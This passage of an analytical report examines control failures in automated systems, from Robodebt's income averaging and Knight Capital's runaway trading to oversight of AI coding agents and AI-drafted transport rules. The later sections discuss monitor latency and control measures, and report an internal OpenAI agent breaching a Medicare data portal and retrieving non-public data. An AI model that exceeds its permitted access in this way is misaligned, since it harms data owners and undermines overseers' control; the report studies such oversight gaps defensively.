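4. Wherever this average was high enough to reduce the person's benefit, the software recorded an overpayment, and the department demanded the money back, often with a 10% penalty.

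Suppose someone earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13. They claim benefits only when they have no work, and correctly report zero income. Their annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the software counts A$13,000 as undeclared income. If the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the software bills them 13 × A$450 = A$5,850, plus a penalty of A$585, although they owe nothing.

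In STAMP's terms, the software's process model assumed a steady income. In this example, the model has the right total for the year but the wrong income for all 26 fortnights. A dishonest person who earned A$2,000 in each of the 13 fortnights for which they claimed benefits, and reported no income, would produce the same annual total, claims and reported zeros. No calculation on these data could tell the two people apart. The department needed evidence about individual fortnights, such as payslips.

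Averaging causes no error when income is steady, and some of the people the department pursued had been overpaid. But people with steady jobs are less likely to go on and off benefits, so the assumption of steady income was least accurate for the group the software checked.

### From 20,000 files a year to 20,000 letters a week

For years, the department had compared its records with the tax office's, but had treated a difference only as a reason to investigate further. Officers read about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted each person and, if necessary, required the employer to give more detail. Under Robodebt, the department planned to review 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 letters a week, so an error in the rule could reach as many people in a week as it previously could in a year.

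The expected savings depended on removing the officers. The department deliberately left its compliance division's phone number out of the letters so people would have to respond online. It also made recipients prove they did not owe the money, sometimes for periods five years earlier, although its website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their employers had since gone out of business.

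Many people never replied, because the department had written to an old address or because they did not understand what it wanted. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% made contact. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* includes the inquiry's conclusion that, based on those results, 60% of the planned reviews would probably produce inaccurate debts. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. Replying did not always help, because people who confirmed that the employer's annual figure was correct got no warning that the software would then average it.

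The design treated a missing answer as confirmation. Foodinho's system made a similar mistake when it recorded a crash of its own app as a failed identity check.

Some people first heard of their debt from a debt collector. The department also seized tax refunds, mostly through notices that its software generated automatically. The Royal Commission concluded that people had been "traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". It knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after receiving debt demands. In 2026 the Federal Court referred to many documented deaths connected to the debts.

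### Warnings that corrected cases but not the rule

The government had legal warnings before it launched the scheme, and many more followed:

| Date | Source of the warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers and policy staff at the Department of Social Services, who doubted that averaging was consistent with the law | The proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging |
| December 2016 and January 2017 | Welfare groups, news reports and a departmental whistleblower | Ministers defended the scheme |
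| Early 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who asked about its legality | Officials gave a false explanation |
| By mid-2018 | Tribunal members, who set aside averaged debts | The department corrected those cases and kept the rule |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm, in draft advice that averaging was not permissible | Nobody finalised the advice or acted on it |
| March 2019 | Government solicitors, in a court case | The department sought further advice |

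The Ombudsman had the best early chance to stop the scheme. When he pressed for earlier legal advice, Social Services gave him the 2014 opinion and claimed that Human Services had since met its objection by letting people correct the employer's figure, but the proposal had always included that step. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the software's rules accurately captured what the law required, and ministers then cited his report against every critic. An independent check that relies on the organisation it is checking for its evidence can do more harm than no check, because it also discredits critics who are right.

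The tribunal had better evidence, but each decision changed only the debt under review. The department did not appeal, and nobody published decisions at this level, so outsiders could not easily see the pattern. These corrections hid the fault, much as workers hide a manager's error when they quietly fix a bad instruction.

Two court cases forced a change. In the first, the department recalculated the applicant's debt as zero, which could have ended the case without a ruling. But it also asked for advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who said in September 2019 that averages alone could not establish a debt. The government settled the second case, in which the Federal Court declared the same. On 19 November 2019, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from the tax office's figures.

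This history supports the fifth prediction, with the qualification, suggested by the Bhopal case, that a channel outside the flawed controller works only if it reaches someone who can change the rule. It gives less support to the third prediction, that a high controller learns late and from condensed reports. Briefings to the minister in 2016 omitted the staff's concerns, as a summary can. But senior officials had known about the legal problem since before the launch, and the Royal Commission found that the minister knew the scheme was issuing inaccurate notices. As at Amazon, people above the software had information that it lacked.

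Automation mattered in Robodebt, even though officials chose the rule and staff applied it by hand in the pilots. It removed most of the people who would have looked at a file and seen that the person was a casual worker. According to the whistleblower, the remaining officers were not allowed to check the software's results against evidence that people had already supplied.

### Refunds, settlements and findings of misconduct

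According to the Royal Commission, the government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. People affected also brought a class action, which first settled for about A$112 million in 2021. The Commission then disclosed thousands of documents that their lawyers had never seen, and two of the claimants sought to reopen the settlement.

Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, called the scheme "a fiasco in public administration" and approved a new settlement on 23 June. According to the judgment, the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of about A$4,100 each. The government will pay up to A$475 million in additional compensation, plus legal and administrative costs. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement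 approved* that about 125,000 people have registered for a share. They can choose an individual assessment or a fixed payment, which is A$1,750 for most people who repaid money they did not owe. If the debts contributed to a person's death, close relatives who developed a psychiatric illness as a result can claim.

Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* page, updated in October 2026, gives March 2027 as the latest expected date for fixed payments and mid-2028 as the start of individually assessed ones, so some people will have waited more than a decade since their first letter.

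A public service taskforce found that 12 officials had breached the code of conduct a total of 97 times, according to SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*. The breaches included creating a culture that stopped people from raising problems. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of the six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One intentionally misled Social Services while officials were preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and the other intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Commission cleared the other four of corrupt conduct. It did not refer the two to prosecutors because much of the key evidence was inadmissible in a criminal trial.

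The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made 57 recommendations. Several would add the feedback that was missing, including a system for alerting senior officials to important tribunal decisions and a body to audit automated decisions. It also recommended that agencies make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. This would have been very effective against Robodebt, because anyone who knows how casual work is paid can see what is wrong with dividing annual income by 26 to estimate fortnightly pay.

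### A proposed AI compliance officer for insurers

Language models have made another kind of compliance checker possible. The model reads a written rule and a case and judges whether the case complies, instead of applying a formula.

*Multi-Agent AI Architecture for Regulated Insurers* (Kurz, 2025) proposes building such checks into an entire company. Separate agents would manage an insurer's capital, choose and price risks, settle claims and look for fraud. A compliance agent would examine every action they proposed, pass those within legal, environmental, social and governance limits unchanged, and block the rest. An orchestrator would then check that the actions were consistent with one another, and could veto, override or delay them before they took effect.

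The second check is for decisions that are acceptable separately but not together. Suppose two agents each plan to commit €60 million of the same €100 million reserve. Each plan is within the limit, but the orchestrator would reject the pair.

Kurz's fraud agent also avoids one of Robodebt's worst features. It flags suspicious claims for further review, and its objective subtracts a penalty for false alarms:

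score = correct flags − μ × false flags

Suppose 60 of every 100 flags are false, in line with the Robodebt pilots, and the other 40 are correct. The score is 40 when μ = 0, which makes the scheme look like a success, but −20 when μ = 1. Robodebt's managers measured success by the number of reviews completed and the money saved, which amounts to setting μ to zero.

Kurz reports no implementation or test of the design. Its central formula assumes that the compliance agent correctly identifies which actions are lawful. Robodebt's software also applied rules that were supposed to represent the law. If the compliance agent misinterprets a regulation, every other agent in the company will work within the wrong limits, and the orchestrator may detect no inconsistency in their actions.

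The feedback channels are another weakness. Regulators would question an interface agent whose outputs pass through the orchestrator, and language models attached to the orchestrator could write the audit statements. Kurz rejects a separate communication agent because it would dilute accountability. But routing everything through the orchestrator would leave a regulator in much the same position as the Ombudsman in 2017, who depended on the organisation under investigation for an account of its conduct. The design requires logs of every query, which would help if the regulator could read them and the underlying claim files without going through the orchestrator.

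### What tests of compliance judgements measure

*AIReg-Bench* (2025) tests how closely language models agree with legal experts about compliance with the EU's AI Act. A language model generated the samples and the experts annotated them. The first experiments, with leading models of the time, showed both promise and limitations. *CompliBench* (2026) tests how well models judge whether dialogues contain violations.

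Measuring a model's agreement with experts is sensible but not enough, because an expert and a model that read the same false document can agree and both be wrong about the facts. The inspectors at Moerdijk who checked that documents existed had this problem, and so would a model that received only an annual income.

An average accuracy figure is also a poor guide to how many people a checker will wrongly flag. Suppose that 2% of a million benefit recipients have been overpaid, and that a checker catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It flags 19,000 people correctly and 49,000 incorrectly, so 72% of the people it flags were not overpaid. In a test where half of the cases were violations, 95% of the same checker's flags would be correct.

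*Verdict Without the Rule* (2026) concerns rule sensitivity, which is how much a model's verdict depends on the rule it is given. A simple test is to keep the facts and change the rule. If the law counted average annual income, the person in the constructed example would owe A$5,850, so a model should reach opposite verdicts under that law and the real one. If its verdict stays the same, it is probably relying on what such cases usually look like. Rule sensitivity matters most when the law has just changed or when an agency's manual differs from the statute.

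### Which errors could return

Unlike Robodebt's software, a language model could read a payslip, a bank statement or a letter explaining that a café had closed for the winter. It could detect irregular earnings and request details of particular fortnights, as the department's officers used to do. It could also compare an agency's procedure with the statute and report a conflict, but this would have added little in Robodebt's case because people had already told the department that averaging was unlawful.

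The Robodebt error most likely to recur is inferring a debt that the data can't support. An annual total doesn't show what someone earned in March, but a model given only that total can still write a persuasive paragraph concluding that they were overpaid. Robodebt's notices did not explain how the software had calculated a debt, which at least made some people suspicious. A fluent explanation of a wrong debt might persuade more people to pay it. Whatever technology it uses, an agency could also keep the burden of proof on recipients, treat silence as an admission and judge the checker by the money it recovers.

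Language models might also make such a scheme harder to stop. Robodebt applied one rule to everyone, so one court declaration was enough to discredit it. A language model has no short list of business rules to publish, and it may make different decisions about two people with the same facts. An agency that lost a case could say, perhaps sincerely, that the model had made a mistake about one person. To show that the problem was wider, lawyers or auditors would have to run many test cases through the same model with the same instructions, and the agency would have to let them.

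The agency could have prevented the central error with an ordinary program placed after the model. The program would have blocked any demand unless the file contained evidence of earnings for each fortnight in question. The person in the example would then have received a request for information about 13 fortnights, and if they had not answered, the agency would have had to ask the employer.

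## Supervisors slower than what they supervise, from Knight Capital to AI coding agents

Robodebt's software could send 20,000 letters in a week, while the courts took years to rule on the calculation behind them. Some difference in speed between levels is normal, and a safety control structure depends on it. A thermostat reacts within minutes, a building manager changes its setting a few times a year, and a regulator may revise the heating rules once a decade. Engineers call it time-scale separation when each level acts much more slowly than the one below it. The lower level then has time to settle, so the effect of one instruction is visible before the level above issues another.

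But a supervisor also has to stop harm in time:

detection time + decision time + action time < time until the harm is irreversible

The same supervisor may therefore need to be slow to change its instructions and quick to stop a dangerous process.

### What delay does to a correction

A simple equation shows why a manager with old information should make small changes. Suppose that a manager wants to keep a backlog of orders at a target level, and that the backlog in week t exceeds the target by x(t). Every week the manager removes a fraction k of the excess shown in the latest report, but the report is d weeks old:

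x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−d)

The backlog settles at its target only if

0 < k < 2·sin(π/(4d+2))

With up-to-date reports, the limit on k is 2, so a manager can overcorrect and still reach the target eventually. The limit falls to 1 if the reports are one week old and to about 0.28 if they are five weeks old.

Suppose the backlog has been 100 orders above target, the reports are one week old, and the manager removes the whole reported excess each week (k = 1). The first correction brings the backlog to its target. The next report still shows an excess of 100, so the manager removes another 100 and the backlog falls to 100 below target. The same delay then makes the manager overcorrect upward, and the backlog keeps cycling through 100, 100, 0, −100, −100, 0. With k = 0.5 it would overshoot but settle, and with k = 0.25 or less it would not overshoot.

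The limit on k is the value at which the swings neither grow nor die away. Substituting a steady wave of frequency ω into the equation gives ω = π/(2d+1) and k = 2·sin(ω/2). At this limit a full swing takes 4d + 2 weeks, which is 6 weeks in the example and 22 weeks when reports are five weeks old. A manager who sees the backlog rise and fall over 22 weeks could easily mistake the swing for a seasonal pattern.

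A manager with older information therefore needs to make smaller corrections. If the reports are five weeks old, removing 30% of the reported excess every week will make the swings grow. The alternative to small corrections is to make the whole correction at once and then change nothing for five weeks, until the reports show the result.

The manager in the equation has no memory, whereas a competent person would subtract the corrections already under way. An AI manager could do the same if it kept a reliable record of its own instructions, which Luna did not always do. Even a good record shows only what should have happened, because staff may have ignored the instruction or demand may have changed.

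### Two ways to lose the separation

The separation can fail when the lower level becomes too fast for its supervisor, or when the upper level revises its orders before it can observe their effects.

Replacing a human manager with a faster one can easily cause the collapse from above. Suppose a human manager reviews the backlog once a day, using day-old figures, and removes half of the excess each time, so k is 0.5. The delay is one step and the limit on k is 1, so the backlog settles. An AI manager then takes over and reviews the backlog every hour, but the figures are still a day old. The delay is now 24 steps, and the limit on k falls to about 0.06. If the AI manager also removes half of the excess at each review, the backlog will swing more and more widely, only because the manager acts more often.

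Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, study this problem mathematically for an AI agent inside a control loop. They distinguish five levels of authority. At the lowest, the agent follows a fixed rule. Higher levels let it adjust the rule's parameters, switch between strategies, rearrange its own workflow and, at the highest, change its goals. Standard results guarantee stability for several of these powers separately, if the agent uses them slowly enough. For example, an agent that switches strategies must on average keep each one for some minimum time. Eslami and Yu argue that combining these powers can destabilise a system even if each is safe alone, and derive joint limits on how fast the agent adapts, how often it switches and how old its information is.

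Their equations describe physical systems such as vehicles and robots, so they can't be used to calculate how many policy changes a company can safely make per month. But they are a reason to worry about an AI manager that can revise targets, procedures and staffing all at once. Agencies could create the same problem for a whole industry if they used language models to revise regulations more often, a possibility raised by the drafting projects in the next section.

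### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost control of its trading software on 1 August 2012. The software followed fixed rules, so the case is a precedent for fast AI agents rather than an example of one. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the morning in detail.

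A program called SMARS split customers' orders, or parent orders, into smaller child orders and sent them to the exchanges. In late July, Knight installed new code in SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was to start on 1 August. The code reused a flag that had once activated Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that signalled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and had not tested whether Power Peg still worked after the move.

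A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. When flagged orders reached that server, they activated Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously because it could no longer detect when to stop. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS.

| | Total in about 45 minutes | Average per minute |
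|---|---|---|
| Trades | 4 million | 89,000 |
| Shares traded | 397 million | 8.8 million |
| Unwanted positions, long and short | $6.65 billion | $148 million |
| Eventual loss | $460 million | $10 million |

All of this came from 212 small customer orders, so each one led to about 19,000 trades on average.

From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". This warning gave them 89 minutes to act before the market opened at 9:30, about twice as long as the incident itself lasted. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

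Once the market opened, senior staff noticed almost immediately a large position building up in an account for unmatched trades. This counts against the third prediction, that a high controller learns late. Staff spent most of the 45 minutes working out what was wrong and what to do. The account held trades from several sources, which made the problem hard to trace. The monitoring screen didn't show the limits on each account, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account had a limit of $2 million, but nothing stopped trading when the position exceeded it. At the average rate in the table, the position would have exceeded that limit in less than a second.

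Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technology staff searched for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, and new orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. The collapse from below had led to a mistake typical of the collapse from above, because the staff changed the system before they understood what it was doing.

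The case supports the sixth prediction, that control degrades when levels no longer differ in speed in the right way, but speed explains the size of the loss better than its cause. According to the SEC, a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event. But without the automation, the same mistake would have cost far less. Eight people each placing an order every ten seconds would have placed 2,160 orders in 45 minutes.

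Knight's slower levels also had plenty of time, almost ten months, to learn from an earlier accident. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added a line to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. A faster reviewer would not have helped if it had also considered only the system that failed.

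The August loss pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The SEC (2013) said the $12 million settlement was its first enforcement action under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access. Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings, so no court tested this account.

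### Coding agents and a 30-minute delay

AI coding agents write and run software for hours at a time, and AI companies use them on their own code. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, the June 2026 study mentioned earlier, examines how such a company supervises them. Its researchers built a model of a generic company from public material, mainly the safety frameworks, risk reports and system descriptions of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, together with laws in California and the European Union. They then applied three methods:

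- Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis treats the published documents as a design and looks for missing controllers, responsibilities and feedback.
- STPA looks for control actions that could be unsafe.
- The Functional Resonance Analysis Method looks for ways in which ordinary variation in several activities could add up to a hazard without any of them failing.

In the resulting model, one AI system monitors the agents' activity, another filters and summarises what the monitor flags, and a small team of people reviews tens of cases a week. They review each case about 30 minutes after the interaction ends. In that time, an agent that acts every ten seconds can take 180 more actions, and a hundred such agents can take 18,000.

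The delay may be much longer than 30 minutes for actions early in a task, because the 30 minutes start only when the interaction ends. Some tasks last for hours or a whole day, according to the study. If an eight-hour run counted as one interaction, the agent would have taken 2,880 actions before the 30 minutes began.

Most of those actions would be harmless or easy to undo, such as reading a file or running a test. In the model, software also blocks some risky actions before they happen, unusual commands need a person's approval, and people normally review code before it enters the company's shared codebase. The half-hour delay matters for actions that get past these checks and have lasting effects. If one action in a hundred did both, each agent would take about two such actions before the review.

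The study identifies two situations in which a correct decision could come too late. The monitor's assessment may arrive after a reviewer has accepted the code. Staff may also shut down an agent after other automated systems have picked up its output, and stopping the agent does not remove those copies. Knight's staff had a similar problem, since disconnecting SMARS would have stopped new trades but not reversed those already made.

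The researchers derive a constraint from the general hazard that the oversight pipeline's latency must be shorter than the agent's "operational velocity". This compares a time with a speed, but they presumably mean that people or software must be able to intervene before a safety-relevant action takes effect. If oversight falls behind, their next constraint requires slowing the agent or holding back its outputs until oversight catches up. If losses have already occurred, the company must halt the agent, audit what it did and redesign the system before restarting it.

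### Rules with no named owner

The June 2026 study also found that public documents describe in some detail how companies enforce access rules for their agents, but don't identify anyone who owns and maintains those rules. This matters because an agent's access can grow while it is in use. If staff grant one reasonable exception a week and nobody removes any, the agent will have 52 exceptions after a year, without anyone having decided that it should have all of them. Reviewers who check each code change separately won't see the total, just as a manager who approved leave requests one at a time could leave a control room short of operators.

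The documents also name no one responsible for three other tasks: assessing catastrophic risk from internal use, reporting incidents to the regulator, and pausing or restricting a model. They name an executive who can allow temporary internal use of a model before a full audit, but no one who can withdraw that permission. The last gap is the most worrying given what happened at Knight, where staff could see that something was badly wrong but had no guidance on when to disconnect.

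*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* acknowledges that owners may exist without being publicly identified, so it shows only that outsiders can't verify who is responsible. The researchers had no operational data and did not confirm that any of the hazards they identified occur in practice. They used a language model to generate about 250 possible loss scenarios, which they checked and grouped into about 30 types. They warn that using the model may have skewed which scenarios they considered.

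In one of their scenarios, a company upgrades the model behind its agents. The agents' behaviour can change overnight, but the monitors are still calibrated to the old model. A supervisor that had months to learn how one model behaves may get only weeks with the next. Faster model releases would shorten that period further, even if each agent worked no faster than before.

### Twelve weeks to report a breach

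Supervision from outside the company can be slower still. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

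Documents tabled in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes, make it possible to divide up the delay:

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI's security team had recorded it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| Until OpenAI e-mailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| Until the Prime Minister's office and national cybersecurity officials knew | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

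The breach took place within about an hour. OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August, so the company may have detected it somewhat sooner, and taken longer to give notice, than the table shows. Either way, 83 of the 92 days passed before OpenAI told anyone in the Australian government.

OpenAI found the breach through a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs. The 30-minute delay in the June 2026 study applies to agents that do a company's coding work. It is evidently a poor guide to how soon a company will notice what an agent did during training or testing, which can take two months even if the company supervises its other agents closely.

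Nobody acted on the e-mail at first, as with Knight's warnings. OpenAI sent it to an address for security tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia noticed it until a daily inbox check almost 36 hours later. The agency confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. Until then, anyone else who found the vulnerability might have been able to use it.

The 83-day delay seems to have done little damage. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information. The delay would have been just as long if an agent had taken patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that it should have handled its response better.

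Australia now plans an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies that do not notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents (ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026)). A government review also recommended that officials consider deadlines for such reports, but it set no rule or start date (EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026)). California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, already requires companies to report safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, although a breach as limited as OpenAI's might not qualify.

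A deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident would shorten only part of the delay. If OpenAI had reported the breach within 24 hours of 12 August, Australia would still have waited 55 days. On its own, such a deadline could also give companies a reason not to look for incidents. Shortening the rest of the delay requires faster detection, which a regulator could encourage by asking companies how long after each incident they found it.

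### Limits, halts, stages and faster supervisors

Rate limits slow the lower level until supervision can keep up. If reviews take 30 minutes and a company accepts at most 20 unreviewed actions per agent, each agent can act once every 90 seconds, nine times slower than acting every ten seconds. Few companies would accept that delay for all of an agent's work. Limiting only lasting actions, such as merging code or changing permissions, would slow agents much less. But rate limits offer little protection when a single action can cause harm, and a slower agent could still have breached the Medicare portal.

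A company can also let agents work at full speed but hold their outputs until someone has reviewed them. This works only if the reviewer knows that something is waiting. Google's quota software delayed a harmful cut for weeks, but the delay achieved nothing because the software notified nobody.

Automatic halts would have helped Knight most. People can take months to choose a limit that a program then enforces in milliseconds, so slow supervisors can still stop harm quickly. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group, but the SEC criticised it for having no automatic link between its overall financial limits and its orders, and for not comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. If trading had halted after one minute, Knight would have lost about $10 million at the average rate. For AI agents, the Australian Signals Directorate, a government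 intelligence and cybersecurity agency, recommends live monitoring and ways to interrupt or halt them (ASD (2026)).

A halt needs a condition that software can recognise. Software can easily check whether more shares have been bought than the customer ordered. But the Medicare agent was researching medical spending on a portal that offered public data, so the software would have had to recognise when research became intrusion. Stopping can also be dangerous. When a fault occurred at the English chemical reactor, the computer left every control as it was, and the reactor overheated. A coding agent that stops halfway through replacing a database could leave the company with neither the old one nor the new one. Engineers must therefore identify a safe state in advance and ensure that the halt leads to it.

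In a staged release, operators apply a change to a small part of the system and wait for the results before extending it. The ASD advises organisations to increase agents' autonomy only as confidence and assurance mature, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*. Knight released its new code in stages over several days from 27 July, but this revealed nothing because the orders that would activate the code did not arrive until 1 August, when the code was supposed to be running on every server. Sending two of the 212 orders first and checking the result would have been a better test.

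Each stage also has to last longer than the feedback lag. Suppose a company doubles its number of agents every week but needs five weeks to learn whether they have caused harm. By the time it has results from the first group, it will have 32 times as many agents. The company is then like the manager who keeps correcting the backlog before the reports have caught up.

Faster AI supervisors are the most attractive remedy because they don't require slowing the agents down. AI companies already use them as monitors, and an AI monitor can read far more activity than any human team. If it reveals problems sooner, corrections can be earlier and larger. But it can miss the same problems as the agents, as the tests on copies of the same model showed, and the human reviewers above it mostly see summaries, which leave out information.

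An AI supervisor can also undo the separation. If it changes agents' instructions every minute while the results take an hour to appear, it will repeat the hourly backlog manager's mistake. It will also make decisions faster than the people above it can review them, which moves the original problem up one level.

An AI supervisor that took some actions faster than others would avoid much of this. It could stop an agent within seconds, much as TCAS orders a pilot to climb, but change the agent's goals or permissions only after the results of the last change had arrived. People would decide whether stopped work could resume. This would work only if false alarms were very rare. A hundred agents, each taking one action every ten seconds, take 288,000 actions in an eight-hour day. If the supervisor wrongly stopped one action in 10,000, people would have to examine about 29 false alarms a day.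 One of the companies in the June 2026 study reported that its staff reviewed roughly thirty cases a week.

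## Language models drafting transport safety rules in the United States

Safety regulations usually change much more slowly than the industries they govern. The US Department of Transportation hopes to speed up rulemaking by having a language model write most of each new rule. The department is near the top of several safety control structures, below Congress and the White House. Its agencies set binding limits for aircraft, pipelines, railways and cars, and companies turn those limits into designs, manuals and training. An error in a rule can affect a whole industry and take years to show, because serious accidents are rare. If a missing requirement made one kind of accident happen every 10 years instead of every 20, regulators might wait a decade for the first accident and much longer for proof that the rate had risen.

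### From hazard to rule

A typical rule goes through six stages:

1. Accident investigations, inspections or research provide evidence of a hazard.
2. Staff draft a proposed rule. It contains the text that will bind companies and a preamble that explains the reasons for it.
3. A White House office, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, reviews the more significant drafts.
4. The department publishes the proposal, and the public comments on it.
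5. Staff revise the text, answer the significant comments and publish the final rule, often after a second White House review.
6. Inspectors enforce the rule, and violations and accidents provide evidence for the next revision.

The U.S. Department of Transportation plans to use AI both in drafting rules (the downward channel) and in handling public comments (the upward channel). Its *Part I-AI Use Case Strategic Alignment* describes "AI-assisted rulemaking", software that helps to find outdated rules, and a tool that categorises and synthesises public comments.

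### The Gemini plan

ProPublica disclosed the drafting plan in January 2026, using department records and interviews with six staff members. At a demonstration in December, a presenter had told more than 100 employees that Google's Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, said at a later meeting that a first draft should take no more than 20 minutes, and that a rule should go from idea to White House review in 30 days. Complex rules normally take months or years to write and revise.

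According to notes of that meeting, Zerzan said the department did not need a perfect rule or even a very good one. "We want good enough," he said, and added, "We're flooding the zone." Zerzan was talking about rules rather than first drafts, which only have to be good enough for people to improve. The more rules the department produces, the less time its staff have to improve each one.

At the demonstration, the presenter typed keywords for a topic from the audience, and Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking. One employee recalled that the document lacked the text for the Code of Federal Regulations, which is the part companies must obey. Another recalled the presenter calling most of what goes into preambles "word salad". The presenter was reportedly not very worried about false statements, expecting staff to catch them.

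The Department of Transportation had 57,000 employees when President Trump returned to office and has since shrunk by nearly 4,000, including more than 100 lawyers, according to federal data cited by ProPublica. An employee briefed on the matter said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished at the time.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's plan may be more ambitious than its practice. Two technology officials in the administration doubted that the department was leading a wider federal effort, and one called the claim marketing. *DOT AI Strategy Part III Compliance Plan* (2025) also acknowledges a gap in the technical capabilities the department needs to use AI at scale.

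### What the department has done since

The department did not respond to ProPublica's request for comment. In July 2026, Deputy Secretary Steven Bradbury said that AI was making the department's rulemaking "faster, more effective", according to Washington Technology's *Transportation looks to AI to accelerate its modernization initiatives* (2026). He gave the example of using AI to digest the tens of thousands of comments that complicated rules attract. ProPublica did not identify the aviation rule, so outsiders cannot tell from its account whether the department has since published it.

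The U.S. Department of Transportation's (2026) AI policy, dated 26 August, requires a "qualified and responsible employee" to review and validate any AI results used for a final action document. "High-impact" uses, in which AI output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect health and safety, among other things, also need approval. A safety rule has such effects, but the department could argue that its employee's judgement, not the model's draft, was the basis for the decision. The officer who approves high-impact uses also audits the policy every year and must communicate the value of AI. For aviation, the officer delegates approval to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

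Under the policy, prompts and outputs are also deleted after seven days unless staff transfer them to a recordkeeping system. On a 30-day schedule, many prompts could be gone before the White House review begins. Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, recommends that reviewers see the prompts, because language models tend to produce what users want to hear. A reviewer should read a draft differently if someone asked the model for the cheapest defensible rule.

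The posted copy of the policy, which is about checking documents, still has a harmless placeholder in its effective date, "JULY XX, 2026".

Other agencies have gone further, using a tool called SweetREX that is built mainly on Gemini. It reviewed more than a thousand sections of the housing department's regulations and reportedly wrote all of the deregulations at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *FAR from the APA*. Staff who disagreed with one of its recommendations had to justify their disagreement in writing. Because objecting took more work than agreeing, a high rate of agreement would be weak evidence that the recommendations were good.

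The courts could become an outside check. The law firm Mintz (2025) described a complaint alleging that agencies failed to answer freedom-of-information requests about AI in rulemaking. Former officials also warn that courts may overturn rules made with AI, because the law requires reasoned decisions and nobody can fully explain how a model reached its output. But a court mostly examines the reasons an agency gives, so it may not notice when a model has written a persuasive preamble for a decision that someone made on other grounds.

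### What a draft can lose

In September 1974 an Eastern Air Lines jet hit the ground short of the runway in fog at Charlotte, North Carolina, and more than 70 people died. The pilots had been chatting about politics and used cars during the descent. The National Transportation Safety Board found that they had lost track of their altitude, and it blamed poor cockpit discipline.

In 1981 the FAA adopted what pilots call the sterile cockpit rule. During critical phases of flight, crew members may perform only the duties required for the safe operation of the aircraft. Critical phases are taxi, takeoff, landing and all other flight below 10,000 feet, except cruise. The rule is short, but a redraft could damage it in several ways:

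| What the redraft loses | Why it was there | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| The reason for the rule | Ordinary conversation had distracted a crew | A later editor sees a needless restriction and narrows it |
| The assumption behind 10,000 feet | Crews are busiest in the climb and descent below that height | Nobody reconsiders the number when aircraft or airspace change |
| The exception for cruise | Some short flights cruise below 10,000 feet | Their crews can never do routine paperwork, and start to ignore the rule |
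| The exception for safety duties | Cabin crew may need to report smoke or ice | A flight attendant hesitates to call the pilots |
| The shared definition of a critical phase | Airline manuals and training use it too | The same words mean different things in different documents |

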